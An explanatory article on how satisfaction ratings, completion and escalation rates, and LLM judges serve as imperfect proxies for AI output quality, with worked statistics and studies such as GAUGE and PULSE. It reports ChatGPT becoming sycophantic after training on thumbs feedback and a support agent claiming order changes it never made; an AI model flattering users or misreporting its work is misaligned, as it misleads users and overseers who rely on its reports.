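# User satisfaction, task completion and escalation rates as measures of AI output quality

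## What are these measures, and why are they used in place of checking the output?

User satisfaction, task completion and escalation rates are statistics that organisations use to judge how well an AI system works once people depend on it. They are proxies for output quality, meaning that they are easy to measure and people use them in place of something that is hard to measure. Output quality is how correct, complete and useful for its purpose a well-informed judge with access to the facts would find the system's output.

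A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI system to answer 10,000 customer requests a month, mostly about parcels, returns and refunds. Its logs record every conversation in full, every query the system sent to the order database and when each customer left. The retailer can use them to count how many customers clicked on a star rating and how many ended up talking to a human. But the logs don't show whether the system quoted the right returns policy for a particular pair of shoes, or whether a customer who closed the window had got what she came for. Somebody would have to check each case against the order records and the policy to find out.

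### The measures and their denominators

Of the month's 10,000 interactions, 2,000 pass to a human and 1,500 end when the customer stops replying. The retailer counts the remaining 6,500 as finished tasks because either the customer confirmed it or the log records that the system carried out the request. At the end, 800 customers answer a survey, and 600 of them give four or five stars.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Value |
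|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 800 customers who gave a rating | 10,000 interactions | 8% |
| Satisfaction rating (share satisfied) | 600 ratings of four or five stars | 800 ratings | 75% |
| Task completion rate | 6,500 tasks finished under the rule | 10,000 attempted tasks | 65% |
| Escalation rate | 2,000 handovers to a human | 10,000 interactions | 20% |
| Containment rate | 8,000 interactions that never reached a human | 10,000 interactions | 80% |

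A satisfaction rating is a user's own score for an interaction, given as stars, a survey answer or a thumbs up or down. Some operators report the share of satisfied users, as in the table, and others report the average score. Both are calculated only from the people who answered, usually a small minority. Containment, by contrast, counts too many people, because its numerator includes everyone who did not reach a human, even the 1,500 who left without comment.

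These rates depend heavily on how sessions are counted. Microsoft's reference list of metrics for Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, bases resolution and escalation rates only on "engaged" sessions, which exclude people who left after the greeting. If 1,000 of the retailer's silent customers did that, excluding them would raise its escalation rate from 20% to 22% and its completion rate from 65% to 72%, with no change in the system. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, one of these products may also record several sessions where the other records a single conversation. A customer who gets an answer about a parcel and then needs a human for a refund could count as one escalation in two sessions or one escalation in one session. Two companies that both report a 20% escalation rate may therefore have measured different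 things.

### Why not check everything?

If a reviewer needs seven minutes to read a conversation and compare it with the order records, reviewing the month's 10,000 conversations takes about 1,170 hours, the full working time of seven people. A retailer that wanted three independent opinions on each conversation would need more than twenty reviewers. Contact centres faced this problem before they had AI systems to supervise. Their trained evaluators typically audit less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026).

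Work that requires more skill takes longer to check. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts needed over an hour on average to grade each comparison between finished pieces of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert takes 404 minutes to do one of those tasks and 109 to review someone else's attempt. An organisation that reviewed every output would use up 27% of the labour it had hoped to save, before correcting any mistakes.

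Some of the facts needed to check an output also become available too late. A customer may discover only weeks afterwards that a promised refund never came. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because the correct label for a live case is often delayed, costly or unavailable. Expert review doesn't settle every case either, since two experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

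The retailer can review a random sample. Reviewing 400 conversations takes about 47 hours and estimates the overall failure rate to within four or five percentage points. This is worth the time, but it leaves 9,600 conversations unexamined and would miss a small decline in quality. Operators therefore add quicker checks, two of which are very common.

An LLM judge is a large language model that an operator prompts to score another system's outputs. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) includes the form that one such judge fills in. The judge receives the agent's instructions, the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. It must decide whether the task ended in success, failure, partial success, an appropriate transfer or an appropriate refusal of something out of scope, and whether the agent claimed an action that it did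 not perform. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human rating costs roughly a hundred times as much as using an AI judge for the voice-agent evaluations that Salesforce runs.

A verifiable check tests the outcome without relying on anyone's impression of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The retailer could likewise look for the refund in its payment records, but it has no record that would show whether an answer about which shoes run small is correct.

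### What makes a proxy valid?

Imagine that a reviewer with unlimited time went through the whole month and found 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs wrong or incomplete. That 30% is the base rate of failure, how common failure is in the pool before anyone consults a signal. Say 1,300 of the failures lie among the 6,500 finished tasks, 900 among the silent departures and 800 among the escalations. The 1,300 are false accepts: bad outputs that the completion rule let through. They make up 20% of everything the rule accepted. (Dividing by all 3,000 failures would give 43%, so a "false accept rate" also needs its denominator.)

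The 20% failure rate among finished tasks means little without the 30% rate among all tasks for comparison. Finished tasks were less likely to have failed, so the completion rule carries some information. If 30% of finished tasks had also failed, the retailer would have learned nothing from the rule, but could still have announced that 70% of finished tasks were correct. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon audit of customer-service agents, makes this comparison for an LLM judge that had access to the agent's actions and the company's policy. Of the conversations the judge accepted, 20.0% had failed a verifiable check, against a base rate of 40.2%.

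When people call a proxy valid, they may mean that it separates good outputs from bad ones, which is called discrimination. They may also mean that it ranks systems correctly, so that the better version gets the better score. Or they may mean that it gives the true level of quality, so that 70% of outputs are good when the score is 70%, which statisticians call calibration.

A proxy can rank two versions of a system correctly and still be a poor guide to single outputs or to the true share of good ones. Suppose a signal passes 70% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones. Version A of the retailer's system, with 70% good outputs, scores 64%, and version B, with 60% good, scores 62%. Averaged over 10,000 interactions each, that gap is too large to put down to chance, so the signal ranks the versions correctly. But it is still a weak guide to any single output, because 23% of the outputs it passes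 in version A are bad, compared with 30% of all version A's outputs. Version A's score is also six points below the true level.

A signal can rank the worse version higher when its error rates depend on the system. Suppose it passes 95% of good outputs from either version, but only 20% of A's bad outputs and 50% of B's, because B writes more persuasively when it is wrong. The signal still passes good outputs more often than bad ones within each version, but A scores 72.5% and B, the worse version, scores 77%.

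Measured proxies behave similarly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges pick the better answer in 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. Every judge agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a median agreement of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet two of the judges ranked the nine systems almost as the voters had, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while another judge's correlation was 0.17. Some of the poor agreement must come from the votes, since each pair had only one voter, who may have chosen oddly or preferred an answer that was not the correct one. Still, a judge's good ranking did not show that its individual verdicts were safe to act on.

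Good rankings also tend to come from comparing agents whose success rates are far apart. The judge in *GAUGE* ordered 25 agent configurations almost as the verifiable check did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, against under 1% for pairs far apart. The 31% is uncertain (the interval runs from about 12% to 50%), but teams deciding on a release are usually comparing close pairs.

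Score level is the easiest of the three to lose. Sayyad and colleagues scored the same 209 support calls with three models from one family. The third matched human rankings about as well as the others did, though all the correlations were low, and it rated several qualities markedly lower than the human raters had. A company that switched to it would see its scores drop with no change in its voice agent. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test built from real workplace sessions, reports a similar result. Capable judges ranked systems in broadly the same order but used different absolute scales, and stronger judge models generally scored more strictly. *Dear Algo* (2026) therefore advises validating the whole instrument, meaning the model together with its prompt, scale and pass mark, and treating a new pass mark as untested.

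### Monitoring, choosing and training

How much these problems matter depends on how the measure is used. A biased proxy may be good enough for an operator who monitors a running system and wants to know whether something has changed, provided the bias stays constant. If the retailer's escalation rate rises from 20% to 28% in a week, somebody should look into it, whatever the exact relation between escalation and quality. But the rise may reflect a change in the customers rather than in the system, for example because of a courier strike.

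A known-good set removes that doubt by holding the requests fixed. It is a collection of inputs with outputs or pass criteria that reviewers have approved. If the retailer keeps 200 such cases and its system passed 190 of them at acceptance, the baseline for later runs is 95%. The courier could not have caused a later fall to 176. Running the set before each release also warns the retailer of problems earlier than customers would. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters*, a guide for contact centres, classes satisfaction scores and handling times as trailing signals, which are worth tracking for business results but don't show whether an AI agent is competent.

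A proxy has to meet a stricter standard when it is used to choose between versions, because any bias must be the same for both. On live traffic, operators usually run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to one version or the other and compare the results. Randomisation makes the two groups of users alike, but one version may still be better at earning high ratings that its output doesn't deserve.

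A proxy may be good enough for one purpose but not for others. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial-risk team at Meta that had to wait 60 days to learn whether customers in an experiment had paid. A model's early prediction matched the direction of the eventual result in 23 of 27 comparisons (Meta altered the figures slightly for confidentiality). The team now uses the prediction to decide whether to go ahead, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the precise size of an effect. Another group at Meta wanted a proxy for advertising quality to train a model on, but every candidate failed the same validation procedure.

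Training is the most demanding use of a proxy. When a developer rewards a model for scoring well on one, the model is pushed towards whatever outputs raise the score, including kinds that nobody had seen when the proxy was checked against quality. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it in order to control something.

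OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to compare versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests, and in an April 2025 update it also used that feedback as a training reward. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company writes that the feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concludes that using it as a reward had probably helped make the model too eager to agree with its users. The A/B test did not reveal the problem because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

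## Who gives ratings, and what does their average measure?

Users leave most interactions unrated. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) describes an Amazon chatbot that shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after every answer. Over two months, users asked it 8,029 questions and rated 270 of the answers, about 3%. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent OpenHands asks for a star rating each time it stops work and gets one for about 5% of interactions. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform.

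The few users who give ratings are mostly negative about some systems and mostly positive about others. At Amazon, 85% of the ratings were thumbs-down. OpenHands averaged 4.07 stars out of five, and 70% of the ratings on the fundraising platform were fives. The three systems may differ that much in quality, or different kinds of users may have chosen to respond. It is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

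### How silence distorts the average

Statisticians call the error that arises when some people don't answer a survey nonresponse bias. For an average rating it is, in large samples:

bias = covariance of response propensity and satisfaction ÷ mean response rate

The bias in an average rating depends on the covariance between customers' satisfaction and their response propensity, which is their probability of giving a rating. The covariance is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to answer, and negative if dissatisfied customers answer more often. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits the link between bias and covariance to work by Bethlehem in 1988.

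Suppose that 8,000 of the retailer's 10,000 interactions leave the customer satisfied.

| Share who reply | Satisfied customers who reply | Dissatisfied customers who reply | Response rate | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of satisfied, 8% of dissatisfied | 160 | 160 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 5% of satisfied, 2% of dissatisfied | 400 | 40 | 4.4% | 91% |

In the first row, the average of propensity times satisfaction is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and the product of the two averages is 0.032 × 0.8 = 0.0256. The covariance is the difference, −0.0096. Dividing it by the mean response rate of 0.032 gives −0.30, so the survey result is 30 percentage points below the true 80%. The same calculation for the second row gives an overestimate of 11 points.

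More traffic doesn't correct the figure. With 320 ratings, the margin of error is about five and a half points either way. A hundred times as many customers would shrink it to about half a point, but the result would still center on 50%, which is wrong.

A low response rate does not prove bias, since the survey would still show 80% if 3% of both groups replied. But it makes small differences in willingness to reply matter more, because the error depends on the gap between the groups' response rates divided by the overall response rate. If 34% of satisfied and 40% of dissatisfied customers had replied, the same six-point gap as in the first row would have caused an error of less than three points. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, study American election surveys with 65% nonresponse. They estimate a correlation of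 only about 0.14 between willingness to respond and opinion, and correcting for it shifts the results modestly.

Even the trend can mislead if the bias changes. Suppose the retailer replaces an emailed survey with a prompt that appears when a customer types "thanks", and the reply rates move from the first row of the table to the second. Measured satisfaction rises from 50% to 91%, although the system hasn't changed. A change in who replies can also hide a decline. If true satisfaction falls from 80% to 70% while the reply rate rises from 2% to 3% among satisfied customers and falls from 8% to 6% among dissatisfied ones, measured satisfaction rises from 50% to 54%.

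### The Amazon update

Something like this may have happened to the Amazon chatbot, which its developers updated between February and March. Zhao and colleagues compared the ratings from the two months, adjusting for users' roles and time at the company, and found that average feedback had risen by 0.16. Their second estimate included the unrated answers. An LLM-based tool scored answers on six qualities, such as whether they stuck to their sources and whether they covered the whole question. The researchers used the rated answers to model how these scores related to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then predicted the feedback that the unrated answers would have received. By this estimate, average feedback had fallen by 0.06. Both results were statistically significant.

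The second estimate is more plausible, because the answers' scores for groundedness, relevance and coverage had dropped too, and the direct comparison used only 134 ratings. But it isn't conclusive, because the number of questions more than quadrupled between the two months, so the March users may have been different people asking different things. The model also assumes that the scores relate to satisfaction in the same way among users who don't rate answers as among those who do. On one group of questions, both methods showed a fall in feedback, by 0.36 according to the ratings and 0.03 according to the model. The paper attributes the smaller figure to the removal of self-selection bias, but a model that predicts feedback poorly would also produce small changes.

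The team later used the same model to test a fix before release. It generated new answers to the old questions and predicted a gain of 0.03.

### Why the missing ratings are hard to fill in

Thumbs counts alone are not enough to correct the bias, as Morandi and Viswanathan explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). The counts depend on three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, how often satisfied users reply, and how often dissatisfied users reply. The operator wants to know the first, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts give only two equations. If the retailer receives 160 of each, 80% of its customers may be satisfied, with reply rates of 2% among satisfied customers and 8% among dissatisfied ones. The counts would be the same if 50% were satisfied and both groups replied at a rate of 3.2%, or if 20% were satisfied and the reply rates were 8%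 and 2%.

The usual remedy is to reweight the ratings by group, so that a topic with 30% of the traffic counts for 30% of the average. This corrects for topics whose users give ratings unusually often, but not for dissatisfied users giving ratings more often within a topic. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) warns that reweighting can even add bias when satisfaction determines who answers.

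The retailer could have this problem if half its customers ask about parcels, where 90% are satisfied, and half ask about refunds, where 70% are, making overall satisfaction 80%. Suppose dissatisfied customers reply twice as often as satisfied ones on both topics, at 12% against 6% for parcels and 4% against 2% for refunds. The raw ratings then show 74% satisfaction. Weighting the topics equally gives 68%, which is further from 80%, because the higher reply rate among parcel customers had partly offset the bias from dissatisfied customers replying more often.

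Morandi and Viswanathan tried to supply the missing information by adding rough assumptions about how readily people click. They tested the method on a public collection of AI answers, 62.5% of which were good by GPT-4's scores, with simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. The raw average was 26%, and reweighting by topic raised it to 38%. With the assumptions, the estimate was 55% (95% interval 38% to 72%).

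The test was lenient because the method assumed a typical reply rate of 7% for satisfied users and the simulation used the same average. When the simulated users had no tendency to complain, the correction made the estimate worse, missing by 12.5 points when the raw average missed by 2.5. A 34-point interval is also too wide to reveal a decline from one month to the next. An operator would learn more by checking how a random sample of its users fared, whether or not they had given a rating.

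### What is the user rating?

Even if every customer replied, it would be unclear what the average rating measured. One of the fundraising platform's customers gave the lowest rating with a complaint about the website, calling the process "too convoluted" and asking why refunds weren't available from the transactions page. Similarly, a customer could give the retailer's system one star for correctly quoting a strict returns policy.

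The wording of the question affects how much a rating reflects things other than the agent. OpenHands asks users to "rate the agent's performance", which at least focuses them on the agent. If a retailer asked "How was your experience?", the answers would also reflect the courier and the returns policy. According to the psychological research that Potteiger reviews, people answer a rating scale with an overall impression, which depends heavily on their mood at that moment and on the emotional peak and the end of the experience, but they answer an open question with recent, concrete details. A retailer that rewords its survey should therefore not compare the new results with the old ones.

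Chen and colleagues asked for a rating as soon as the agent stopped, to tie the rating to a particular piece of work. But at that point a programmer may not have run the code, and a customer who has just been promised a refund doesn't know whether it will arrive. If the retailer asked a week later, its customers would know more, but fewer of them would probably reply.

Strong reactions probably prompt many ratings, and an average conceals them. An average of 4.0 stars could mean that everyone gave four, or that three quarters gave five and one quarter gave one. The second case indicates a serious problem for a quarter of raters. Reporting the share of low ratings beside the average would reveal it.

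People also use the scale differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, analysed 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from one to five while planning things like trips and recipes in Chinese. LLM judges given no information about the user gave scores that correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. Reusing the score that the same user had given to a similar reply in another task, without judging the new reply, raised the correlation to 0.33. A judge given a summary of the user's rating history reached 0.36. These judges ran on a small model, and stronger models did somewhat better, but the result still suggests that much of a rating reflects the person who gives it. The average can therefore fall because a few strict raters join.

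Ratings of single replies and of whole conversations can differ too. A customer might give a thumbs-up to four helpful replies and a thumbs-down to the fifth, which refuses a refund. Satisfaction per reply is then 80%, but the same customer may give the conversation one star.

Counting by reply also gives more weight to long conversations, which are often the ones that went badly. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 conversations about programming and found that satisfaction, as scored by an LLM judge, declined as conversations grew longer and users spent more of them correcting errors. If 80 of the retailer's conversations have two good replies each and end well, and the other 20 have ten replies each, half of them good, and end badly, then 72% of replies are good and 80% of conversations end well. Both figures are correct, but a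 dashboard that switches from one to the other will show an eight-point change.

### PULSE and prediction-powered inference

Chen and colleagues built a method called PULSE to make better use of scarce ratings when comparing versions of an agent. They applied it to more than 36,000 OpenHands sessions from 15,000 users. Only 1,747 trajectories, the records of what the user and the agent did, had a rating, and those ratings came from nearly 1,000 people.

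The researchers described each session by 15 features. Three are the type of task, the number of user messages and their tone. Seven record failures by the agent, such as misunderstanding the request or leaving work unfinished, and five record actions in the version-control system git, such as publishing the code to a shared repository. A language model labelled the features that require reading, and the researchers trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to predict the rating from all 15. Its predictions had a weak correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for three LLM judges that read the whole trajectory.

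PULSE does not simply fill in the blanks with these predictions. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few real measurements with many predicted ones. For each version of the agent:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The average real rating is what an ordinary A/B test would use. The bracket compares the predictor's scores for the unrated sessions with its scores for the rated ones. If the unrated sessions score lower, the rated sample probably contained too many easy sessions by chance, and the estimate moves down. If the predictor scores every session half a star too low, the error cancels in the subtraction. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the predictions affect the estimate. PULSE calculates λ from the data, and it is larger when predictions follow real ratings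 closely.

Suppose 150 rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 3.9 for those sessions and 3.8 for 3,000 unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.1 + (3.8 − 3.9) = 4.0. With λ = 0.5, it is 4.05. With λ = 0, the predictions have no effect and the estimate is 4.1.

Across four comparisons, PULSE's 95% confidence intervals were on average 39.5% narrower than those from ratings alone. For the effect of replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, the interval from ratings alone was −4% to +12%, which is inconclusive, while the interval from PULSE was +2% to +8%. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%, and switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 lowered it by about 7%. A change to the agent's memory settings had no clear effect.

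The gain ranged from 6% for the memory test to 69% for the planning test. The average is surprisingly large, because even with unlimited unrated sessions, the interval can shrink only to √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. A correlation of 0.29 would make it 4% narrower, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The paper reports that the predictor explained some tests' sessions better than others. The model may also have made predictions for sessions it had already learned from, which would make the intervals too narrow. For these reasons, other operators may not see a gain of 40%.

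More importantly here, PULSE also requires the rated sessions to be like a random draw from all sessions. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Only the number of user messages differed noticeably, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32, which means that a random rated session has more messages than a random unrated one about 66% of the time. The other differences were small, and Chen and colleagues conclude that users who don't leave ratings probably run into similar problems.

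This is reassuring about the features but not about satisfaction, which they predict poorly. In the retailer's case, 80% of customers were satisfied, but only 50% of those who replied were. If the logs of satisfied and dissatisfied customers look alike, the model predicts 50% for everybody, the bracket is zero and the estimate stays at 50%. PULSE therefore cannot be relied on to remove self-selection, though it can make up for a shortage of ratings.

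Random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a new version can change which users give ratings. Users who send more messages rate more often. In the rated sessions, GPT-5's users sent an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude's users, so the two groups of raters may have differed in other ways too.

However, the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions and found concrete reasons for the ratings, such as repeated test failures and missing software components. Still, ratings and benchmarks can favour different models. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, while users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task, though some of those comparisons had as few as 35 ratings per group.

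### Satisfaction inferred from conversation text

An operator can also have an LLM judge read every conversation and estimate how satisfied the user was. This gives a score for all 10,000 of the retailer's interactions, not only the few that customers rated. How accurate these scores seem depends on whether researchers compare them with the users' own ratings or with the judgments of other people who read the transcript. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), for example, paid annotators read pairs of dialogues and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying.

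| Study | Checked against | Agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Three outside readers, 150 conversations | Correlation 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outside readers of single replies | Over 87% of cases |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Outside readers, 175 pairs of dialogues | 59% of ratings |
| Potteiger | Customers' own ratings | Correlation 0.47 |
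| Chen and colleagues | Users' own ratings | Correlation 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Wang and colleagues | Users' own ratings of single replies | Correlation 0.13 to 0.21 |

The 59% is better than it looks, because two annotators agreed only 47% of the time. But judges and outside readers work from the same text and can make the same mistakes. Users know things the text doesn't show, such as whether the advice worked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use feedback from users, yet LLM judges frequently preferred the answers written without it.

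Even in Potteiger's study, with its 0.47, the model missed most of the low ratings. The study used GPT-5.4 on a text-analysis platform run by Dimension Labs, the company behind the paper. Of the 3,911 rated conversations, 355 had a low rating of one to three stars. The model caught 31% of those, about 110, and about half of its warnings were false alarms. It agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a rating was good or bad, but labeling every customer satisfied would also have been right 91% of the time. Politeness accounts for some of the misses. One donor, who had been charged twice and not refunded, wrote politely, and the model predicted four stars. The donor gave one star and called the episode "a definite run around".

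LLM scores can also be too high or too low overall. Zhang and colleagues had annotators score 112 whole conversations, giving extra weight to how they ended, and found that LLM scores tended to be too high. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested gave lower ratings than the users did, so no standard correction would suit both.

An inferred score does let us compare customers who rate with those who don't. Potteiger's counts imply that the model classified 5.6% of rated conversations as unsatisfactory, against 17% of unrated ones. If its classifications are equally reliable for both groups, about 14% of the customers who didn't rate would have given a low rating, compared with 9% of those who did. The ratings on this platform therefore probably make the service look better than it was, which is the opposite of the bias that Morandi and Viswanathan assumed.

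That calculation has a weakness, because the reliability of the verdicts could be checked only for customers who gave ratings. An operator that calibrates a judge on its ratings carries over the peculiarities of the people who rate and of the question they answered, along with the raters' mistakes. If customers give five stars to a confident answer that misquotes the returns policy, a judge that predicts stars perfectly will also give it five.

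## Do satisfied users get correct results?

The idea that satisfied users have usually got what they came for is older than modern chatbots. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, built it into a formula for comparing spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for train times:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. Researchers list in advance the facts that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and time. Kappa is the share of exchanged facts that match this list, corrected for matches expected by chance. Each cᵢ measures a burden on the caller, such as the number of utterances or corrections. N puts these quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression, which finds the combination of success and burdens that best predicts users' satisfaction ratings. Researchers can then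 predict satisfaction from the logs instead of surveying users.

The paper illustrates the method with invented data on two train-timetable agents. Agent A exchanges 79.5% of the facts correctly and agent B 59%. Chance would give 7.9%, so A's kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079) = 0.78, and B's is 0.55. But A's callers have to make many more corrections, and the regression gives corrections a weight of 0.78, against 0.40 for success. B therefore gets the higher performance score, 0.44 against −0.44. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the invented example shows that a score fitted to satisfaction can rank the less accurate agent higher even when users care about accuracy.

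Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights from one system would hold for another, so the weight given to success, if any, has to be measured for each system. Researchers have since fitted the model to real conversations, including 544 dialogues that the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, measured whether satisfied users of a coding assistant got correct results. They hired 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot to check whether iTrust, a medical-records program used as a test bed, met 148 requirements from HIPAA, the American law on health data. For each requirement, Copilot had to judge how fully the program complied, give its reasoning and point to the relevant code. Two experts worked out the reference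 answers.

The programmers agreed with Copilot 91% to 94% of the time. On a four-point scale where 3 means "agree", their ratings averaged from 3.27 for the compliance verdicts to 3.34 for the code locations. But only about 15% of Copilot's code locations were right, and it found about 14% of the locations on the experts' list. Its compliance verdicts scored 0.38 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect answers. In one case, Copilot was asked about procedures for creating passwords and cited the code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed with the answer.

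These raters had the relevant training and were asked whether they agreed with the answer, which is closer to measuring correctness than asking whether they liked the conversation. They may still have checked less carefully than people responsible for a real medical system would.

The researchers then fitted the PARADISE model to 32 of the conversations and kept three of 21 possible predictors. Satisfaction was lower when Copilot's responses were longer and when more of its turns supplied information, and higher when it took the initiative. Task success was not among the three, and the researchers conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction. That conclusion is too strong for 32 conversations. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134, and in a sample this small a real correlation of 0.3 would fail the significance test more often than not.

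### Failure among satisfied and dissatisfied customers

The clearest test so far comes from *GAUGE*, the Amazon audit of customer-service agents. Bodhwani and colleagues took 14 models from six providers and ran most of them at two randomness settings, which gave 25 agents to compare. In about 3,700 conversations, the agents handled retail and airline requests from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. A verifiable check, based mainly on the final state of the company's database, determined whether each task succeeded.

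To measure satisfaction, the researchers had three people who didn't know which tasks had succeeded read the same 150 conversations and rate each one from 1 to 7. The conversations came from a companion experiment with 12 versions of one agent, some of them deliberately broken, so failures were common. The following table uses the published counts and treats a rating of at least 5 as "satisfied".

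| Readers' rating | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 40 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 110 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 150 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% failure rate among satisfied conversations, in the top row, matches the base rate. Learning that the readers were satisfied did not change the odds that the task had failed, so ratings like these would not help the retailer decide which conversations to review. The 57.5% by itself mostly reflects how many failures the researchers put into the sample. If the agents had failed 5% of the time, equally useless ratings would have come with a failure rate of about 5% among satisfied conversations, and the service would have looked excellent.

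The full range of ratings was no more informative than the cut-off at 5. Its correlation with success was −0.15. The AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.44; random ratings would give 0.5. The readers also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these correlated with success more strongly than 0.17 in either direction.

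In one of the failures, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent made 12 of the 13 required calls to the company's systems correctly and reported that both modifications were complete, but it never changed one pending order. The missed order isn't apparent from the conversation, which the readers rated 5.5 out of 7.

### How far the result can be trusted

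With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% interval for the difference between the first two rows of the table is about 18 percentage points either way, so those rows alone can't rule out that satisfied customers fail considerably less often. The correlation is better evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. Its interval runs from roughly −0.3 to just above zero, which rules out a strong positive relationship in this sample.

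A more serious limitation is that the readers were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They saw only the text that a customer would see, and they would never receive an order. It would therefore have been surprising if their ratings had followed the database closely. A real customer knows which shirts she ordered and eventually finds out what colour they are, so her rating might be more informative.

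The customers were also synthetic. The researchers gave the simulated customer one of six personalities, including an anxious one and a sceptical negotiator. Agents succeeded with these two equally often, in 38% of cases, but the satisfaction scores given by an LLM playing the shopper differed by 1.2 points between them. Real customers also have moods, but researchers can't look these up in a script to work out how much they affect ratings. The slightly negative correlation may arise because an agent that correctly refuses a request forbidden by company policy can still leave a bad impression.

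Bodhwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in SimulatorArena, a collection of conversations in which AI tutors helped people with mathematics. A wrong answer came at the end of 12 of the 31 conversations (39%) that people had rated at least 8 out of 10. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 11 × 30 = 330. The conversation received a human rating of 10 out of 10.

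This confirms that people can be very pleased with a wrong answer. Whether their ratings were informative depends on the failure rate among all 50 graded conversations. A high rating was a fairly good sign of a correct answer if 60% of those conversations were wrong, but uninformative if 39% were.

### The agent that was cut off politely

The companion experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout and changed only its settings. Eight versions worked normally or nearly so. The other four had limits so tight that they could hardly finish a task. (A token is a piece of text, typically shorter than a word.)

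| Version | Tasks passed | Average human rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions | 65% | 4.2 (from 3.2 to 4.7) |
| At most 96 tokens per output | 20% | 2.9 |
| At most 72 tokens, 12 steps | 2% | 3.1 |
| At most 48 tokens, stops at first error | 0% | 2.7 |
| At most 6 steps | 0% | 4.6 |

Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction as nearly flat while success collapsed. Their group averages support that, since the three versions with the best settings averaged 3.8 and the four broken ones 3.3. But three of the broken versions got lower ratings than every working version, so the readers did notice that something was wrong. A limit on output length visibly cuts messages off in the middle. The fourth broken version, which was limited to six steps, wrote normal, courteous messages but ran out of steps before it could carry out the request. It never completed a task, yet its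 rating was the second highest of all 12.

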